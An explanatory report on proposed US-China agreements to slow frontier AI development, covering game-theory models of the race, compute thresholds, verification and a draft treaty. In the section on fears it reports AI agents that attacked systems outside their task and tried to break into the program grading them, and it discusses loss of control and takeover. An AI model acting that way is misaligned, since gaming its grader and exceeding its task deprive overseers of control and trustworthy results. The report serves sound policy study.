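# International agreements to slow the AI race, and how citizens can press for them

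## The AI race and what an international agreement is

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. A few American companies lead it, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and the governments of both countries treat the outcome as a matter of national power. An international agreement to slow the race would be a deal between states, centred on the United States and China, that limits how quickly anyone may develop these systems or how capable they may become. No such binding agreement exists. Proposals range from shared safety tests to a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.

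The word "superintelligence" now has a second meaning in Washington. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An American official who uses the term may therefore be referring to an ordinary chatbot.

### Who is racing, and for what

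Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead among American companies, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* lists Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax as the Chinese challengers. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models.

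The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in mid-2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months, using data up to 1 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. These estimates leave out models that the companies keep in-house, so the gap between the laboratories themselves could be quite different.

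The companies want customers, and the American ones face cheap or free competitors. But money is only one motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to bring faster cures, rapid economic growth and a great deal of military power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with ten million of them working on military strategy and ten million more on weapons research. In his view, a country three years behind would be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei's company gains from an American lead, but Trump makes a similar claim, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there is probably no second place. Beijing wants its open models used widely around the world and accuses Washington of trying to build an AI monopoly.

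The swordsmen in that comparison are three years behind, while the measured gap is a few months. A single winner therefore depends on a small lead growing into a large one. The usual explanation of how that might happen is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, and the successor can do the same. Whoever built such a system first might pull far ahead of every rival, and might also lose track of what the systems were becoming. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company had not reached that point. By September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process was starting across the industry.

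### What people fear

Advocates of an agreement often cite three dangers: loss of control, misuse and conflict between states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, covers the first two at length.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates beyond anyone's control and that regaining control is costly or impossible. Something like a small version of this has already happened in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, when a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was minor. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

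Others fear a far worse outcome. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a system able to disempower humanity permanently would plausibly drive it extinct. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would be lethal. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms humans at every task. The survey only records opinions, and nobody can measure the true probability, but it does show that researchers outside MIRI share the fear.

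A person with bad intentions could misuse a capable AI model even if the model never disobeys its users. The standard examples are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a project meant to get them fixed. An attacker with the same model could look for flaws to exploit.

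Conflict between states is the danger that comes most directly from the race. Scher and colleagues warn of AI capabilities that undermine deterrence and so reward whoever strikes first. A government that expects its rival to gain such a capability soon has a reason to act first. Suspicion is already high. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as possible weapons against Chinese infrastructure.

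### Compute and chips

Most proposals for an agreement start from hardware, because hardware is the part of AI that inspectors could count.

Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on a large amount of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is a four followed by 24 zeros. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of that period, performs very roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, the training would take one chip about 250 years, or 3,000 chips about a month.

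So a serious contender needs thousands of chips, and very few firms can make them. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that Nvidia designs many of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures their key components, and the Dutch company ASML supplies crucial machines to the manufacturers. He speculated that about three factories in the world make all the central processing parts. One H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town.

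This makes chips a bottleneck, unlike code and ideas, which anyone can copy. The United States already uses this bottleneck by barring China from the most advanced chips. Chinese companies have still come within months of the frontier, which suggests that controlling chips may not be enough to control AI. One reason is that algorithms keep improving, so developers can get a better model from the same compute each year. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, therefore has to change over time or it will cover the wrong models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

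### From talks to treaties

Governments can commit themselves to one another in more and less serious ways, and news reports tend to use "agreement" for all of them.

Dialogue is the least demanding form of international cooperation: officials meet, compare worries and promise only to meet again. After Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue talks on AI, but the Associated Press reported that little had come of it by September. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the agency that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but that the two leaders could still do something useful by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

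Practical arrangements are a step up, such as the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has moved to set up with China. The next step is a declaration, in which governments endorse shared principles. A government that ignores its own declaration may be embarrassed, but it breaks no law.

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. It may be called a treaty, convention or protocol, and the name makes no legal difference. Under the general rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must carry out a treaty in good faith, and if one party seriously breaches it, the others may suspend or end it. A treaty creates duties only for states that have consented to it, and no world police force enforces it. "Binding" means that a violation is unlawful and that the other parties may respond, which is much weaker than its meaning in a contract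 between two companies.

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which belongs on none of these rungs. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. No foreign government is a party to it, and Chinese developers have no duties under it.

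A treaty takes effect in steps. Negotiators first agree on a text, which governments then sign. A signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, though the full obligations do not yet apply. Each state then ratifies the treaty, the domestic act by which it accepts the treaty as binding. In the United States, this needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. The treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met, usually a set number of ratifications and sometimes those of particular countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

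Twenty months was not slow for diplomacy, but AI can advance a great deal in that time. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete on their own was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold between the signing of such a treaty and its taking effect, and negotiators may need years before that to agree on a text.

### Four aims that people confuse

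An international agreement on AI could have any of four quite different purposes. Its purpose would determine what it means for a company that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one.

Under common safety standards, the company may train the model but must show that it is safe enough to release. Amodei's proposal for American law follows this pattern and borrows from aviation. Outside testers would examine each powerful model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block its release. Amodei wants allied countries to coordinate such rules. The tests take time, but these standards don't limit how fast capabilities may grow.

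Red lines prohibit particular uses of AI. A company may train and sell a model, but nobody may use it for prohibited purposes, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. Amodei's call to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, while allowing them for defence against foreign enemies, is a domestic example. Red lines are easy to explain to voters, and governments can accept them without giving up any chips, but this also means they do little to slow the race.

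Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping all development. A company might have to wait, or take smaller steps, while safety work catches up. Amodei has spoken of "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needs to pace itself, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

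A halt forbids the training run altogether. Scher and colleagues want states to stop all progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

Even the people closest to the subject blur these distinctions. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing down rather than stopping or pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable." A company may be willing to pause under conditions that its chief executive thinks will never be met, but his calling a pause "undesirable" makes the two statements harder to reconcile.

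Supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt disagree mainly about whether anyone knows how to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks careful developers can manage it with more time, and that an extra year or two would help a lot. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to align such systems with human values, including the regulators who would write the standards. If so, a slower race would still produce unsafe AI. But if Amodei is right, a halt gives up years of medical and economic progress to avoid a danger that better engineering could have reduced.

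### From an open letter to draft treaties

The idea of a coordinated slowdown reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signers, according to Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). The total later passed 31,000.

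No leading laboratory paused. Musk announced xAI that July, and has since indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had then. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, which is why he now wants to slow down.

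Another weakness of the letter was that it called for a verifiable pause without saying who would verify it or why a laboratory in Beijing should go along with one in San Francisco. The treaty drafts that followed were meant to address these gaps. For instance, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap on training compute, which states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand than its first, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. More than 134,000 people have signed it. That November, Scher and colleagues published the full text of a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce such a halt.

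In under three years, the request had grown from a six-month pause by companies to an open-ended ban enforced by governments. It grew because one country would gain little time by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States did so, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. More recent measurements suggest the gap is even smaller. Chinese developers might slow down too if they had no new American models to learn from, but the delay would still be short.

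People disagree about whether two countries can be brought to hold back. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, says that China has already rejected a slowdown and that no one could check its promises anyway: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Scher and colleagues think that verification is possible but concede that the political will is missing. This leaves open whether an agreement between rivals who distrust each other could hold back the most dangerous AI and, if it could, whether ordinary voters can do anything to make their governments sign one.

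## Why rivals race and when a deal changes that

Two governments can both believe that an AI race is dangerous and still keep racing, even if neither is stupid or malicious. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens and shows fairly precisely what an agreement would have to change.

### A race in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two states each choose whether to race towards the most powerful AI or to hold back. If only one races, it takes the lead and gains 30 points, while the other loses 30. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead. Both would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 2% if both hold back, 10% if one races and 20% if both race.

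If both hold back, each expects to lose 2 points, which is 2% of 100. A state that races alone gains 30 and loses 10 to the risk, for a total of +20. Its rival loses 30 and the same 10, which comes to −40. If both race, each gets −20.

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings +20 instead of −2 if the rival holds back, and −20 instead of −40 if the rival races. So both race and get −20, although both could have had −2 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The same logic underlies the common argument that "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this reasoning in order to dispute it.

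Now suppose that racing is more dangerous, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if one state races and 60% if both do.

| One state | Its rival | Its result at 10% and 20% | Its result at 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | −2 | −2 |
| Races | Holds back | +20 | −10 |
| Holds back | Races | −40 | −70 |
| Races | Races | −20 | −60 |

Racing alone now yields −10, which is worse than the −2 each state gets if both hold back. A state that trusts its rival to hold back will therefore hold back too. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing yields −60 and holding back alone yields −70. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma or a coordination game. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is at least 56% sure that its rival will.

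The two games differ in how much danger a state adds by racing. In the first game, a state that breaks mutual restraint adds 8 percentage points of risk, which is small compared with a lead worth 30. In the second, it adds 38. So a government can think AI is terribly dangerous and still race, if it believes most of the danger will be there whatever it does.

In the assurance game, an agreement mainly has to convince each side that the other is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it must also penalize cheating, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 22 points by cheating. If cheating is detected with probability d and the penalty is P points, the expected penalty is d × P, which has to be at least 22. A penalty of 40 points therefore requires a detection rate of at least 55%, while a penalty of 100 requires at least 22%.

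In theory, harsh penalties can make up for weak inspections, but in practice they must also arrive before the cheater's lead is too large for others to punish it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, draws a similar lesson from a career fighting money laundering. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, and that a pact needs only to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the better choice.

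### Which game the states are in

Nobody knows the real payoffs, but recent models show which quantities matter. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. Both are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country hurries, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival hurries has a chance x, below one half, of being first.

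The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from hurrying, (0.5 − x) × (A − B), is greater than the harm from the added danger, c, and an assurance game when it is smaller. Suppose hurrying raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and first place is worth 60 points more than second. Hurrying then gains the country 18 points. If the added danger does less than 18 points of harm, each country hurries whatever the other does. If it does more, mutual restraint can hold.

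Rivals that meet repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other's cheating in later rounds. AGI weakens this deterrent because, in the RAND model, the game ends when somebody builds it, so there may be no later round. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems unlikely to arrive in the next round, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. This is a reason to negotiate early, since the threat of later retaliation deters less as AGI gets closer.

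Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a leader and a laggard. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. The outcome depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. When two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. The states are in the assurance game between these two values, and they race below the lower one.

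These thresholds assume that both sides are fairly sure how capability turns into victory. If the uncertainty doubles, the first threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8, because cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage. It drops by about as much if second place is worth 30% of first place instead of nothing.

When one state has a lead, the one that is behind may be the hardest to bring into a pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides took equal care. By the same equations, it would pause even against a racing rival once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard would keep racing until that ratio reached about 3.6. Between those two ratios, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

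They conclude that room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, because people increasingly fear losing control. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Their evidence consists largely of opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. It shows that concern has spread, but a government that opens a safety institute may still prefer winning the race to a moratorium. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

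### When knowing more makes a race worse

Verification lets states learn about each other, which one well-known model suggests could be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

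A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts safety until a further cut would add as much risk as it gains in the chance of winning. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the safety level s = μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill counts relative to cutting corners. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill counts for more. If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, also capped at 1, so the winner is more careful when its lead is larger.

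With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 2, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when both are public. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they are public, even a strong team takes risks if its rival is close in capability, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

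The ranking of private and public information depends on the model's assumptions, however. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the same formulas give 56% for private information and 42% for public. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. It finds that public information is more dangerous only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise public information helps, because a laggard has less reason to gamble when it can see how far behind it is.

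In their historical cases, both a mistaken belief about a rival and public knowledge of its progress spurred a race. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik was public, and it pushed the United States into the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't confirm it.

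More important for a treaty, the teams in these models can't make agreements. They learn how strong their rivals are and use that to decide how hard to race. Treaty inspectors would instead check whether a rival is keeping to the limit. In the assurance game, that knowledge lets a state hold back. Armstrong and his co-authors note that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements, and that agreements could lead teams away from the dangerous equilibrium.

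So the finding isn't a good argument against transparency in a treaty, but it affects what inspectors should report. If they revealed each side's full capabilities and the treaty then collapsed, two close rivals would know exactly how close they were. Inspectors would be safer confirming that nobody has crossed the line and disclosing little else. The extra harm from fuller disclosure may be small, though, since public tests already track the gap between American and Chinese models to within a few months.

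### Slowing down alone

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

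In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week pause as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. This nonprofit studies the future of AI and wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Nobody can check this forecast directly, but a small effect is plausible because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur notes, and the others have promised no matching delay.

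A company that holds back can also fall behind its rivals. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October and had warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The post also cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. It mainly objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one. If rivals can't tell whether a company has slowed down, they have no reason to slow down in return.

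Amodei replies with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could spread practices such as outside testing, which may also help with recruitment. It is less likely to spread a long pause, because a competitor gains most from a pause by not joining it. Amodei evidently sees the limits, since he also wants laws to control the pace of the whole American industry.

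Even a law that bound every American company would leave China free to continue. Some people in Washington would therefore rather work on getting further ahead.

### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. To do so, they would have to tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models through "distillation", which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

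The paper's first reason is political. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI could remove this limit. Anthropic fears that if the Chinese Communist Party led in AI, it could automate repression at home, export the tools to other autocrats and gain a military advantage over democracies.

A lead might also make AI safer. When two rivals are level, companies feel pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this: in the public case, the winner's safety level rises with its lead. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are currently less careful. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When an American government test used a common method for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious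 requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they will go best when the United States is well ahead. *The IAEA Solution* gives this view some theoretical support. It describes a self-enforcing pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard stays out of one dangerous technology. The leader would have less to offer in such a pact if it had no discoveries to share.

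Many American officials share the goal, if not every argument. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 also stresses American leadership. Anthropic stands to gain from controls on its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. The proposed lead is ambitious, at roughly two to six times the gap that British testers measured in mid-2026.

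A deeper objection is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. A state that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbour into arming too, leaving both less safe. Abraham and colleagues explain that the problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. AI fits this description well. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview for repairing software, but according to the company's own paper, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared the model to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" in an opponent's hands while China was still sharpening its swords.

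China may therefore see a lead that Americans consider insurance as preparation for an attack, and may speed up in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model in which a wider gap makes a race safer when the rivalry is mild and more dangerous when it is bitter. By that reasoning, the value of a lead depends on how hostile the two countries are, and trying to gain one could make them more hostile.

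*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience would help against cyberattacks or a surprise from a rival, but it is harder to see how it would save a country from an AI system that nobody could control.

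### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the assumptions behind the race to argue against it. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. They also grant that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. If so, they argue, a race would be extremely dangerous even for the country in front.

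A nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to launch a pre-emptive attack on the leader's data centres or chip factories. The leader could hardly hide a project that needs so much construction and electricity. The rival might steal the leader's work instead of attacking, but then the leader would lose its lead. The rival might also hold off if it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Taiwan is an obvious flashpoint because the chipmaker TSMC is based there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

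A leading state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system could give one state a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew too fast for anyone to catch up. Growth that fast would also leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control. If control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

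From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will. This is why they believe verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

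The invented example above required 56%, and the difference comes almost entirely from the chosen numbers. In the Katzke and Futerman table, a state that holds back alone does only one point worse than it would in a full race. That small gap is reasonable if a race would be nearly as bad as defeat, but people who want to win the race deny that it would be.

Another of their examples makes the condition clearer. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares about survival will then build, despite the danger to everyone. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to below 10%, the same government would hold back. Verification can therefore be imperfect, as long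 as it keeps that chance below 10%.

The argument is strongest against people who expect a single, decisive victory. Anthropic doesn't quite fit, because it says there is no finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, a country that fell behind could recover, so China would have less reason to launch a desperate attack, but the United States would also have less reason to take desperate risks. That leaves a more moderate case for staying ahead of an authoritarian rival, which is compatible with a narrow agreement on the worst dangers. Amodei wants both coordination with China on safety and continued export controls. Beijing would have to accept limits from a country that is also trying to keep it behind, and if the model by Roussel and colleagues is right, a laggard has the most to gain from refusing.

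### Whether China wants the same prize

All these models assume that the prize is the same for both states, which may be wrong. There is certainly evidence of Chinese ambition. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. According to Anthropic, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and Chinese military planners hope that AI will help them overtake the United States.

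But Chinese policy also strongly emphasizes using AI throughout the economy. In its paper, Anthropic itself points to the government's AI+ Initiative and its interest in "embodied intelligence", which includes robots. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on spreading them once they exist. A company's roadmap isn't proof of what the state wants, and a shortage of chips would push China towards cheaper, widely used models even if its leaders wanted superintelligence.

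If Beijing mainly wants AI adoption, a limit on the largest training runs would barely hinder it, and it might readily agree. American officials could then object that China was giving up something it didn't want while continuing to compete where it was strong. Beijing might also not take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, and would then see no reason to accept intrusive inspections.

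The first possibility weakens the American argument for racing. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China hasn't grasped what superintelligence could do, the United States has no opponent to beat to it. An openly declared American race could create that opponent. Even if China is uninterested today, an agreement would need a Chinese commitment that Washington could check, because China could change its mind after American companies had stopped.

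## What an agreement would limit and for how long

The United States could verify a Chinese commitment only if both governments knew exactly what it covered. A promise not to build superintelligence is too vague to verify, because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it. Most treaty drafters therefore limit training compute instead.

Scher and colleagues wrote the fullest draft, the MIRI treaty, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They describe its numbers as best guesses, but it gives a good idea of how much a halt would have to control.

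### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Article I bans the development of superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can hardly test for that ability, so the practical limits are on training compute. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Models that already exist when the agreement takes effect may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

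The ban would apply to models less advanced than the best of 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum computing power allowed, and by the middle of that year developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded the limit. Many of those models have public weights, so governments couldn't recall them. People could keep using them but couldn't improve them much.

A company planning a run in the monitored range would have to show officials its code, data and an estimate of the compute needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only training methods from an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model developed worrying abilities. Officials could also allow larger runs for purposes they considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

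Article V covers any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft, compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to register all clusters above the limit and gather them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still run permitted models on them.

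The figure of 16 H100s follows from the compute limits. With a fast, low-precision number format, that many chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a modest model but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

Article VIII restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers get around a limit on compute. It covers methods that make general-purpose AI much stronger or cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Officials would monitor some of this work and ban anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would stay legal.

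The United States has tried something similar with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. No court has settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from revealing how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would probably raise the question again, since the leading AI companies alone employ roughly 5,000 researchers.

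Most of the remaining articles concern inspections, disputes and enforcement, with military strikes on illegal AI facilities as a last resort.

### Who would run it and how it might begin

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and both would have to consent to every decision. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would keep the chip register, test models and propose new thresholds. The director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

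An amendment would take effect as soon as Washington and Beijing agreed to it, so either could block a stricter limit as easily as a looser one. Other countries could recommend amendments but would have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and keeps decisions quick. Every other government, however, would have to accept future rules without a vote on them.

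They sketch six stages as one possible route to the agreement and beyond:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They also start tracking chips.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
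4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice.

The AI hotline that the White House has moved to set up with China would fit into stage two. The first two stages require little and would be useful even if the third never happened.

### Milder designs

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a less drastic treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers could train models of any size, but public AI safety institutes would audit each model above a compute threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold.

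This would be much easier to sign than a halt, and it would let safe models go ahead. The weak point is the audit, because researchers don't yet know how to test for every dangerous ability. The UK's institute has warned that its own evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Test results can also be hard to interpret. A model that fails a hard biology test would probably be no help to a bioterrorist, but passing the test doesn't prove that a model would be much help.

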